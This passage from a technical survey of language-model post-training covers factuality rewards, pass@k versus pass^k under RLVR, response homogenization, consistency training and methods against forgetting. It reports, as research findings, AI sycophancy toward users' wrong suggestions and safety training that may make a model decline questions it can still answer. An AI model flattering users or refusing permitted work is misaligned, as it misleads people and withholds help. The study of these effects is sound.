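| Model | Before | Graded reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards did about equally well, and neither helped the smaller Qwen models. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier results for Qwen3-8B. If a full biography needs 20 true claims, going from 8.8 true claims out of 30.0 to 8.6 out of 13.6 would raise F1 from about 35% to 51%. In the new runs, the all-or-nothing reward raised F1 on biographies only from 39.9% to 40.1%. The teams trained and measured the models differently. Luo, Peng and colleagues may also have spent less effort tuning these rewards,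 since they used them as baselines for their own method.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) could not fully reproduce any of the five methods they tested, which included FLAME and *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They did reproduce FLAME's gain in accuracy, but its win rate was 37.7% instead of the reported 51.2%. This undermines the claim that FLAME does not reduce helpfulness, although the team had to replace the original reward models, which are not public, and a judge that is no longer available.

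Amatya and colleagues' version of *Learning to Reason for Factuality* raised precision on biographies only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and true claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. This version had a tenth of the original training and updated only a small set of added weights, so it is weak evidence against the full method. On a common benchmark built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same method lowered accuracy by about 18 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Across the five methods, they found almost no significant improvement over the untrained model. They did not test the all-or-nothing reward.

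Their criticism of the measures may matter more than any single failed reproduction. They found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies from their version of *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that wrote long answers. Changing the source of evidence, the expected number of claims or the judge also affected the scores more than any training method did. A gain of a few points on one automatic measure is therefore weak evidence that a model has become more reliable.

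### Deciding what an answer should contain

Specifying the content of a good answer in advance can discourage both short answers and irrelevant ones. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) bases its reward on a rubric for each question that lists the information a good answer should cover. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a checklist of facts with a reward for general quality and a penalty for excessive length. Unlike a check of the model's own claims, these rewards can detect missing facts, but they depend on the quality of the list.

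Other methods let the model consider uncertain material without passing it on to the user. Luo, Peng and colleagues use VeriScore to label each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then have GPT-5 rewrite the final answer to remove or soften what came from unreliable steps. Fine-tuning on these examples raised Qwen3-8B's average F1 from 65.6% to 69.1%, though VeriScore also graded the result. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), the model attaches a confidence to each claim so that software can filter out the doubtful ones.

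*Factuality on Demand* (2026) trains a model to meet a level of accuracy that the user sets in the request. Its training examples are answers with the least certain details removed, but only until the required share of claims is true. The model gave more information than the baselines at the same level of accuracy. When asked for answers with no false claims, it succeeded 23.6% of the time, while the baselines never did.

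## Consistency across repeated and reworded attempts

People often give a model the same kind of request many times. A company might use one prompt on thousands of invoices and need every attempt to succeed, while a programmer might ask for 50 versions of a fix and need only one that works. Post-training can make a model more useful to the company but less likely to give the programmer a working fix.

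### Scoring several attempts

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Then

pass@1 = p

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. A benchmark's score on either metric is the average over its problems.

On a hypothetical test with two problems, a base model solves the easier one 50% of the time and the harder one 5% of the time. After training, it solves the easier one 95% of the time and never solves the harder one.

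| Average over both problems | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.275 | 0.475 |
| pass^4 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| pass@4 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| pass@50 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

The tuned model is more reliable but can solve only one of the problems. The base model's pass@k overtakes it at just three attempts.

This loss matters most to people who can recognize a right answer. A programmer with good tests can run 50 attempts and keep one that passes. Someone asking for medical advice usually can't tell which of 50 answers is right, so a high pass@50 is of little use to them.

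To estimate pass@k, researchers usually sample n attempts, count the c that are right, and calculate the chance that a random set of k contains at least one right attempt:

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If 2 of 10 attempts are right, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three contain no right answer, so the estimate of pass@3 is 53%. Putting p = 0.2 into the simpler formula, which underestimates pass@3 on average, gives 49%.

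### More reliable on fewer problems

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same pattern in models trained with RLVR. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by GRPO. They used six test sets and allowed up to 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem (k), depending on the set. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

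Results in programming and visual mathematics were similar, although the starting models there had already received some post-training. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, another trained model failed on four that its starting version could solve and solved one that the starting version could not.

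The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps raised pass@1 on new problems by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by only 0.8. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by another 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by another 4.4, as the model improved mainly on its training problems. Stopping after the first 150 steps would have kept most of the gain in pass@1 and avoided most of the drop in pass@256.

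Even in Yue and colleagues' own experiments, RLVR doesn't always do much to reduce the share of problems a model can solve given many attempts. In their comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms, all six raised pass@1 on new problems to between 24% and 28%, while pass@256 stayed between 67.0% and 69.7%, close to the base model's 69.1%. The GRPO figures in this comparison are the same as those at step 150.

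A KL penalty did not prevent the loss. With a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 was about the same as without the penalty, but pass@128 was much lower. In *Scaling Up RL*, by contrast, the penalty helped preserve variety. Sampling 32 responses per problem during training instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's also helped only a little, so reduced randomness can't fully explain the loss.

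### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Some successes at high k may be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of producing the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. If base models guess more than trained ones, pass@k overstates the base models' ability.

Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers came from sound reasoning or luck by reading solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had a sound solution in five of six clear cases and the trained model in four of six. The programming results followed the same pattern, even though a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. *From Trial-and-Error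 to Improvement* (2025) likewise found by manual inspection that valid reasoning supported most correct answers.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both its answer and its chain of thought (the written reasoning before the answer) are correct. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each chain several times. The base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its RLVR-trained version on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. Its advantage was much less clear on two easier problem sets and absent on Minerva.

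They also explain why RLVR should improve reasoning even though it rewards only final answers. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 20% of the time, sound reasoning earns more reward on average, so training makes it more common. The argument holds only if sound reasoning has this advantage. When a model has a bad habit that happens to give right answers, training can reinforce it.

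The new measure's accuracy depends on its judge. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested three judges, including Wen and colleagues', on 720 correct solutions and altered copies of them. Some copies had a wrong number in the middle of the reasoning but kept the right answer. Others had only the final answer changed, and a third set had the same wrong answer inserted throughout.

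| Version of the solution | V4-Flash accepts | Qwen3.6 accepts | Wen and colleagues' judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| Wrong number in the reasoning | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Wrong final answer | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

None of the judges detected the wrong number. The two larger judges seem to have checked mainly whether the reasoning agreed with the answer. Wen and colleagues' judge also accepted most wrong answers.

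A planted error such as a changed number is small, and the reasoning behind a lucky guess may be much worse. Across the older Qwen2.5 models, CoT-Pass@64 was on average 19.7 points below pass@64, compared with only 4.1 points for newer models of up to 9 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 base models may therefore have gotten some right answers from bad reasoning, but we can't tell how many by using judges that miss planted errors. The manual checks are more trustworthy, though they cover only a few dozen problems.

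Taşaltı and colleagues also found that pass@k depends heavily on the output token limit. On AIME 2026, raising the limit from 16,384 to 65,536 tokens increased pass@64 from 40.0% to 96.7%, because many attempts had been cut off before giving an answer. A model that learns to reason at greater length can therefore appear able to solve fewer problems simply because its attempts hit the limit.

### When training extends reach

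*ProRL* (2025), a study of prolonged reinforcement learning, also responds to Yue and colleagues. According to Wen and colleagues, it suggests that earlier experiments covered too few subjects and stopped before the models had really begun to explore. It reports new reasoning patterns after longer training, but also some loss on pass@k. Wen and colleagues cite a stronger result from *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), which reported significant improvements in pass@k for k up to 1,024 and a lasting advantage on a programming test.

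Training time alone can't explain these differences, since more steps reduced reach in Yue and colleagues' run. However, that run repeated the same 2,000 problems, and the choice of problems seems to matter. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. The model learned to solve some problems it couldn't solve at first, but these gains were offset by a growing number of problems it could no longer solve. A pass@256 score shows only the net result, so it can stay level or fall while the model learns to solve new problems.

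The same study then restricted training to problems with a particular success rate. Training only on problems that the model failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's level on both benchmarks, while training on easier problems could lower it. The model may still be able to solve some of the hardest problems, since a model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt will fail all eight 66% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that a suitable curriculum (a planned selection and order of problems) can take a model beyond its base version.

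Another way to preserve the range of problems a model can solve is to protect those the base model solves only occasionally. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) identifies these problems by sampling from the base model and tries to keep the model's answers to them varied. Most of the method's advantage over ordinary RLVR came from retaining the ability to solve these problems. The evidence covers one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

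Some newer results do not show a crossover, but they may stop too soon to find one. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) introduced its own method, GGPO, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 8,000 updates, and tested it on five benchmarks.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 19.2% | 47.4% | 55.4% | 62.7% |
| GRPO | 42.6% | 61.4% | 65.7% | 69.4% |
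| GGPO | 46.6% | 66.2% | 70.5% | 73.9% |

Both trained models were ahead of the base model at every k tested. But from k = 8 onward, GRPO's lead shrank by about 3.6 points each time k doubled. If that continued, the base model would catch up at about k = 128, within the range where Yue and colleagues saw crossovers. GGPO had a larger lead at k = 32 (11.2 points), but it was shrinking at about the same rate. These figures come from one training run.

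There is also a theoretical argument that RLVR can't extend the range of problems a model can solve. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the debate, cites a proof that algorithms of this kind make no progress if the base model cannot produce any correct answers. But a language model normally gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so in practice "cannot" means that no correct answer turns up in a feasible number of attempts. Training can change that without introducing any new kind of reasoning step.

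*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how a model can come to solve new problems just by getting more reliable at steps it could already do. If a problem takes 50 steps and the model gets each step right 80% of the time, it solves the problem about once in 70,000 attempts, and has only a 1.4% chance of solving it in 1,000 attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 98%, the model solves the long problem 36% of the time. This makes reliability and capability hard to separate on long tasks.

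This could help explain why results differ for agents. Zhai and Shao (*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, 2026) varied the number of attempts, k, and the number of rounds in which a model could use tools. The trained agent's lead over the base model grew as k increased, the opposite of Yue and colleagues' result. They attribute this to tasks that require combining actions in ways the base model can't by itself.

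The evidence so far suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) mostly improves reliability on short problems that the base model can already solve occasionally. If training continues too long, the model may lose the ability to solve some of them. Claims that RLVR lets models solve problems the base model cannot are more convincing for long tasks and for training that concentrates on hard problems.

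### Rewarding one success in several attempts

Ordinary RLVR maximizes pass@1. The effect of training on a different score depends on how much that score increases for a small increase in p. This slope is k(1 − p)^(k − 1) for pass@k and k × p^(k − 1) for pass^k. The table uses k = 8.

| Chance of success per attempt | Slope of pass@1 | Slope of pass@8 | Slope of pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 5.6 | almost 0 |
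| 50% | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 95% | 1 | almost 0 | 5.6 |

Maximizing pass@8 focuses training on problems the model rarely solves and gives almost no weight to those it already solves at least half the time. Maximizing pass^8 would instead make the model more reliable on problems it usually solves, with little improvement on the hard ones. In the two-problem example, training on pass@8 would preserve the model's ability to solve the harder problem but do little to make the model dependable on the easier one.

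*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) trains on the best reward in a set of attempts instead of the average. The paper reports that this keeps a model's outputs varied and leads it to solve more problems. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also uses pass@k as the reward, and reports that the model explored more and that its later training improved. It concludes that exploring new solutions and exploiting known ones can help each other.

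That conclusion is compatible with the opposing slopes if developers use the objectives in turn. Training on pass@k can raise a problem's success rate from 1% to 30%, after which ordinary training has plenty of successes to reinforce. The objectives conflict more when developers have to choose one for the whole run.

### The same wrong answer every time

A model can be consistent and always wrong. Several methods estimate confidence by sampling answers and checking whether they agree, as Tian and colleagues did with 20 samples per question. These methods depend on errors varying between samples. If a model asked for the capital of the Toledo District replies "Punta Gorda" in four of ten attempts and names various other towns in the rest, the disagreement is a reason to check the answer. If training makes the model wrongly reply "Belize City" all ten times, the samples agree and the error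 goes unnoticed.

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, calls this loss of variety response homogenization. Liu sampled ten answers to each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA and grouped them by similarity. When similarity was measured by shared pairs of characters, all ten answers fell into one group for 40% of the questions. The figure was 79% when similarity was measured by meaning.

When all the answers to a question fall into one group, their disagreement is zero whether they are right or wrong. Disagreement therefore had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on these questions, no better than chance. The model's average uncertainty about its next token did only slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.603.

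To find the source of the homogenization, Liu compared models before and after post-training, using 200 of the questions. The table shows the share of questions for which all the answers fell into one group.

| Model family | Base | After SFT | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0% | not available | 28.5% |
| Mistral-7B (Zephyr) | 0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Tülu 3) | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |

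The effect was large in Qwen3 and almost absent in Tülu 3, so post-training need not cause it. Liu attributes it to DPO rather than SFT, but the evidence is thin. In the Mistral family, 1.5% and 4.0% correspond to three and eight questions, and the average number of groups per question fell about equally after SFT (from 9.28 to 8.63) and after DPO (to 8.01).

The headline figure of 40% also depends on the limit on answer length. Liu limited answers to 40 tokens, and short answers have less room to differ. In a test with 50 questions, the share of questions whose answers all fell into a single group dropped from 32% at 40 tokens to 10% at 100 and 8% at 200.

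The grouping has a further problem. According to the paper, two answers belong to the same group if their similarity reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold should make single groups rarer, but their reported share rises from 28% to 55% as the threshold goes from 0.3 to 0.5, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The contrast between the two versions of Qwen3-14B is more credible, because Liu treated both the same way and the average number of groups fell from 9.26 to 3.58. It also fits the large increase in confident errors that Huang and colleagues found after post-training.

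Less varied output makes a model worse at predicting things that vary, such as human behavior. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested models on about 26 million responses from psychology experiments. Base models predicted people's choices better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The differences were small on average but grew in newer generations of Qwen. The post-trained models' most likely choices also matched people's choices less often, which reduced variety alone would not explain.

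### The same answer under rewording and pressure

A model may give the same answer ten times to one version of a question and a different answer when the wording changes. A common cause is a mistaken suggestion from the user. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained were less accurate than their original versions, and the gap widened when users made such suggestions.

Consistency training is meant to prevent this. It uses pairs of prompts that ask the same question, but one prompt adds something that should not affect the answer, such as the user's wrong guess. The model answers the plain question, and training then teaches it to respond to the altered prompt in the same way.

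Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) compared two forms of consistency training in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. Bias-augmented consistency training fine-tunes the model to give the same answer to an altered prompt as it gave to the plain one. Activation consistency training instead matches the model's internal activations on the altered prompt to those on the plain one. Both reduced sycophancy, the tendency to adopt a user's beliefs, by similar amounts.

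Neither form needs a reference answer, because the target comes from the model itself. The target also reflects what the current model can do, so it does not become outdated as the labels in refusal training can. Irpan and colleagues argue that this avoids the capability loss that training on an older model's responses can cause.

Matching the answer the model gives without a user's suggestion limits what the method can achieve. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right when the user suggests no answer, 50 when the user suggests a wrong answer, and 90 when the user suggests the right one.

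| User's suggestion | Right before training | Right with perfect consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong | 50 | 70 |
| Right | 90 | 70 |

Perfect consistency recovers the 20 answers lost to bad suggestions but also loses the 20 gained from good ones. A general benchmark would not show this loss because its questions contain no suggestions, so a fair test has to include users whose suggestions are right. Consistency training also leaves the 30 wrong answers to plain questions uncorrected. The model now repeats them however the question is worded, so rewording it no longer helps to expose them.

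## Skills lost through changes to the weights, and how to keep them

A language model keeps all its skills in one set of weights. Training it to decline dangerous requests changes weights that it also uses for arithmetic or translation, which can make it worse at those tasks. Researchers call this forgetting. Requiring the model to answer brings back an answer it was withholding, but not a skill it has forgotten.

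Each training step moves the weights a short distance against the gradient of the new task's loss, which lowers that loss. Sun and colleagues estimate the side effect on an old skill from the gradients of both tasks:

change in old loss ≈ −(step size) × (old gradient · new gradient)

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive and the old skill improves too. If they are at right angles, the product is zero and the old skill stays the same. If they point in broadly opposite directions, the product is negative and the old loss rises.

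Suppose a model has only two weights, and the loss gradient is (1, 0) for the old task and (−3, 4) for the new one. The dot product of the gradients is −3, so a gradient descent step on the new task with a learning rate of 0.01 raises the old loss by about 0.03. It also lowers the new loss by about 0.25, because (−3)² + 4² = 25. The new objective doesn't include the old loss, so it doesn't penalize the increase.

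### Mixing old text into the new training

OpenAI ran into this problem with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), human judges preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But RLHF also lowered scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English.

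OpenAI's remedy, PPO-ptx, continues some pre-training during reinforcement learning. As *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains, it adds a term for pre-training text to the objective, so that training maximizes

(average reward − KL penalty) + γ × average log-probability of pre-training text

Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary RLHF. In the two-weight example, the extra term changes the gradient from (−3, 4) to (−3 + γ, 4). With γ = 1, the old loss rises two-thirds as fast as before, and with γ = 3 it doesn't rise at all. OpenAI reported only minimal losses of skill with this mixture. But the method needs extra computation, and developers have to choose γ and the text to mix in.

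Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF takes less compute. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compared many remedies on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, and found averaging particularly effective. It also introduced a version that averages different layers in different ratios, chosen to give the highest reward for a given drop in performance on other tasks. This version improved the trade-off further, including on Mistral-7B.

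### What averaging does to accuracy and calibration

That comparison did not measure calibration, but *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) did. It compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Accuracy rose in three models and fell in four, by no more than 3 points either way. ECE rose in all seven, from 0.02–0.07 to 0.33–0.66. In Gemma-3-12B, accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8% while ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.53.

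The models had to choose an option, so abstaining cannot explain the lower accuracy. The higher ECE is consistent with the confident errors that Huang and colleagues found after preference optimization. But the effect varies by model family. In Llama-3.1-8B, ECE on the same test rose only from 0.06 to 0.19, and accuracy improved by 5 points.

To recover calibration, Hu and colleagues combined the two versions of each model. In the simplest form, every weight in the merged model is

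(1 − λ) × base weight + λ × instruction-tuned weight

With linear interpolation, a weight that is 0.10 in the base model and 0.20 in the instruction-tuned one becomes 0.14 at λ = 0.4. The main results use spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two models instead of a straight line, but linear interpolation gave similar results. Merging requires no training and can run without a graphics processor.

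The table shows results for Gemma-3-12B. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions about format and length, and the mathematics column covers the hardest problems in MATH. ToxiGen tests for toxicity, and higher scores mean safer output.

| λ | MMLU-Pro | ECE on MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Mathematics | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 16.3% | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.22 | 40.7% | 38.8% | 43.3 |
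| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.35 | 55.5% | 48.5% | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 55.1% | 58.2 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 55.8% | 86.4 |

At λ = 0.4, the merged model is more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either of its parents, and its ECE is less than half that of the instruction-tuned parent. Hu and colleagues call such merges Pareto improvements over the instruction-tuned model, which is true for accuracy and calibration on MMLU-Pro. But this merge also loses 36 points on IFEval and 17 in mathematics, so it would not be an improvement for someone who wants a general assistant.

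The merge at λ = 0.9 is a better candidate for an assistant because it keeps nearly all the skill in mathematics and following instructions, gains 1.6 points on MMLU-Pro, and has a somewhat lower ECE. But it is weaker on safety, since moving only a tenth of the way back to the base model loses 28 of the 43 points that instruction tuning had added to the ToxiGen score.

Llama-3.1-8B shows a similar conflict. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the merge at λ = 0.7 got 33.0% right, compared with 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the instruction-tuned one. Its ECE was 0.065, almost as low as the base model's 0.058 and far below the instruction-tuned model's 0.320. But it scored 28.8% on IFEval, compared with 73.0% for the instruction-tuned model.

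The gain over the base model on GPQA is also uncertain, because the 33.0% is the score of the best of nine merges, chosen by their GPQA scores. Six of the nine beat the base model. All nine beat the instruction-tuned model, so the gain over that model is more certain.

Hu and colleagues report that merging works better in larger models. In the Gemma family, the best merge beat the instruction-tuned model on MMLU-Pro by more than 4 points at 12 and 27 billion parameters, but by less than 1 point at 4 billion. In the Qwen family, the best spherical merges gained about 1 point at 1.5 billion parameters, 5 at 3 billion and 3 at 7 billion, so the gain did not rise steadily with size. The best λ for MMLU-Pro in the Qwen models was between 0.7 and 0.9, so the paper's suggested default of 0.5 may not suit every family.

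Unlike temperature scaling, merging can improve accuracy as well as calibration. But if calibration is the only problem, a developer may prefer temperature scaling because it doesn't affect the model's other skills. Merging suits tasks that need variety and little instruction-following. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the range of responses in a group of people, the best merge scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the instruction-tuned one.

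It is unclear why a merged model would outperform both of the models it combines. Hu and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning leaves the model at a "sharp" minimum, where small changes to the weights have large effects, and that averaging moves it toward a flatter region, where models tend to generalize better. They do not offer a formal theory of the gains. They also tried moving past the instruction-tuned model by setting λ above 1, and performance quickly collapsed. At λ = 2, Gemma-3-12B scored 10% on IFEval and under 1% in mathematics.

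### What averaging does to safety

Hu and colleagues warn that merging models can weaken safety training and that anyone who does it should test the merged model thoroughly. They also argue that merging openly available models adds no new risk, since the base model is public and, in their view, no merged model is less safe than the base.

Their own results don't quite support this. All nine Qwen2.5-7B merges scored 1 to 2.5 points below the base model on ToxiGen, though differences that small could be chance. A merged model also follows instructions much better than a base model, which could make it more useful to someone with harmful aims. Its score on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed within 3 points of the base model's, but that test doesn't measure how readily a model helps.

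Sun and colleagues found the same conflict when they used averaging to protect Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from the side effects of safety training. Averaging raised its IFEval score from 51.9% to 60.4% but lowered its score on StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests, from 95.5% to 73.4%.

### Learning from the model's own responses

Another way to limit forgetting is to choose training that changes the model less. In *RL's Razor*, Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025) argue that online reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from responses it has just written, causes less forgetting than SFT. In their account, forgetting depends on how far the model's responses to the new task move from the original ones, measured by KL divergence. Many versions of the model can solve the new task, and online reinforcement learning favors those close to the original. SFT can move the model far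 from the original because it pulls the model toward whatever responses the examples contain.

Suppose a model answers a new kind of question with A 30% of the time, B 10% of the time, and C 60% of the time. A and B are right, and C is wrong. Training could produce several different versions of the model that are always right.

| Trained model | A | B | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
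| Keeps the original ratio of A to B | 75% | 25% | 0.92 |
| Always writes A | 100% | 0% | 1.20 |
| Always writes B | 0% | 100% | 2.30 |

Reinforcement learning gives A and B the same reward, but it reinforces A more often because the model writes it more often, so the result should lie between the first two rows. SFT on examples that all use B gives the last row, where the KL divergence is about twice as large but accuracy on the task is the same.

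The example also suggests that the source of the responses matters more than the choice of algorithm. If a developer sampled 1,000 responses from the original model, discarded the wrong ones and kept the rest for SFT, the training set would contain about 300 copies of A and 100 of B, and training on it would produce the result in the first row. FLAME and HALT both fine-tune on the model's own responses, edited or selected for accuracy, so they have some protection against losing skills.

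Other results fit the argument. Kaplan and colleagues found that a KL penalty protected old facts during SFT, and the Granite model that Jha and colleagues trained in mathematics lost accuracy after fine-tuning but gained accuracy from reinforcement learning alone. However, KL divergence on the new task does not directly measure changes on other tasks, so its link to forgetting has to be established by experiment. Staying close to the original model also does not protect everything. A model that moves from the original mixture to writing only A has lost B, which is one way that reinforcement learning can reduce the range of problems a model can solve given many attempts.

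### Restricting the update

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits how training can change each layer. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which freezes the original weights and learns a separate change, the product of two narrow matrices. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, the two matrices together have 65,536 numbers to train, about 0.4% as many.

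LoRA saves a lot of memory, but it limits only the number of independent directions in which a layer can change, and even a few directions can do damage. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used LoRA to train small Llama and Qwen models on several tasks, including two that call for a one-letter or one-word answer. Some of the Qwen models then gave similarly short, meaningless replies to safety-test questions, and an automatic judge labeled many of these replies unsafe. The researchers point out that these labels reflected a loss of capability rather than a loss of safety. A safety score can therefore mislead unless someone also checks that the model still writes sensible answers.

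OGPSA, a projection method proposed by Sun and colleagues, instead tries to find and remove the harmful part of each update. It takes 100 to 200 examples for each skill it should protect and computes the gradient of the loss on them. It then subtracts from the safety gradient any part that lies along these reference gradients. In the two-weight example, the old task's gradient is (1, 0), so the new gradient of (−3, 4) becomes (0, 4). To a first approximation, the step no longer affects the old loss. The new loss falls by 16 times the step size instead of 25 times, so protecting the old task reduces the progress per step by about a third.

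The projection also removes overlap that would have helped. If the new gradient were (3, 4), the ordinary step would improve both tasks, but OGPSA would reduce it to (0, 4). The protection covers only the chosen skills, and it works only for small steps and while the reference gradients are up to date. In the main tests, the researchers used one set of examples for helpfulness and another for truthfulness, and recalculated the gradients every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 in SFT.

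Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct received further safety training on 10,000 examples. The table shows the Qwen results after SFT followed by DPO. SimpleQA is a set of short, difficult factual questions. The "general data" row shows the results when 10,000 ordinary instructions were added to the training data, a form of the InstructGPT remedy.

| Training | StrongReject | IFEval | SimpleQA | MMLU |
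|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.8% | 64.3% | 3.3% | 73.5% |
| Ordinary safety training | 95.5% | 51.9% | 0.5% | 72.1% |
| With weight averaging | 73.4% | 60.4% | 1.6% | 72.9% |
| With LoRA | 100.0% | 29.4% | 0.0% | 64.8% |
| With general data | 73.2% | 56.9% | 3.5% | 70.9% |
| With OGPSA | 97.1% | 64.0% | 3.0% | 70.6% |

OGPSA kept almost all of the model's ability to follow instructions while preserving its resistance to harmful requests. Neither averaging nor general data did both. But OGPSA scored slightly lower on MMLU than ordinary safety training, and the Llama model's IFEval score still fell from 67.3% to 57.7% with OGPSA, compared with 43.3% after ordinary training.

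The paper's headline figure makes the advantage look broader than it is. Sun and colleagues report that OGPSA raised the "average gain" for Qwen from 34.0% to 42.7%. This is the average percentage change across ten benchmarks, so a small absolute change counts heavily if the original score was low. About 86% of OGPSA's advantage comes from SimpleQA, where it scored 3.0% instead of 0.5%. The researchers advise reading the average alongside the individual scores, and the IFEval result is more convincing.

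Safety training may have lowered the SimpleQA score by making the model decline questions it could still answer, rather than by making it forget the answers. The MMLU score hardly changed, which fits this explanation because MMLU requires the model to choose an option. Testing the model on a version of SimpleQA that requires an answer would help to settle this. A drop on IFEval is less ambiguous because it means the model did not do what the user asked, although a changed habit could cause that as well as a lost skill.

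LoRA scored perfectly on StrongReject but lost more than half of its IFEval score, so this run may have trained the model too hard. In Llama, after DPO alone, LoRA preserved IFEval performance much better than ordinary training did (59.0% compared with 41.2%). The evidence shows that LoRA doesn't reliably prevent forgetting, but not that it generally causes more of it.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the choice of reference examples matters. With examples of helpfulness alone, Qwen scored 1.9% on SimpleQA after DPO. Examples of truthfulness alone raised this to 3.2%, but the IFEval score was 61.7%, compared with 63.4% with both kinds. When they never updated the reference gradients, the SimpleQA score fell to 1.5%, no better than without OGPSA. OGPSA lengthened SFT moderately, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, while SFT with general data mixed in took 4 hours 5 minutes.

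### The angle between two goals

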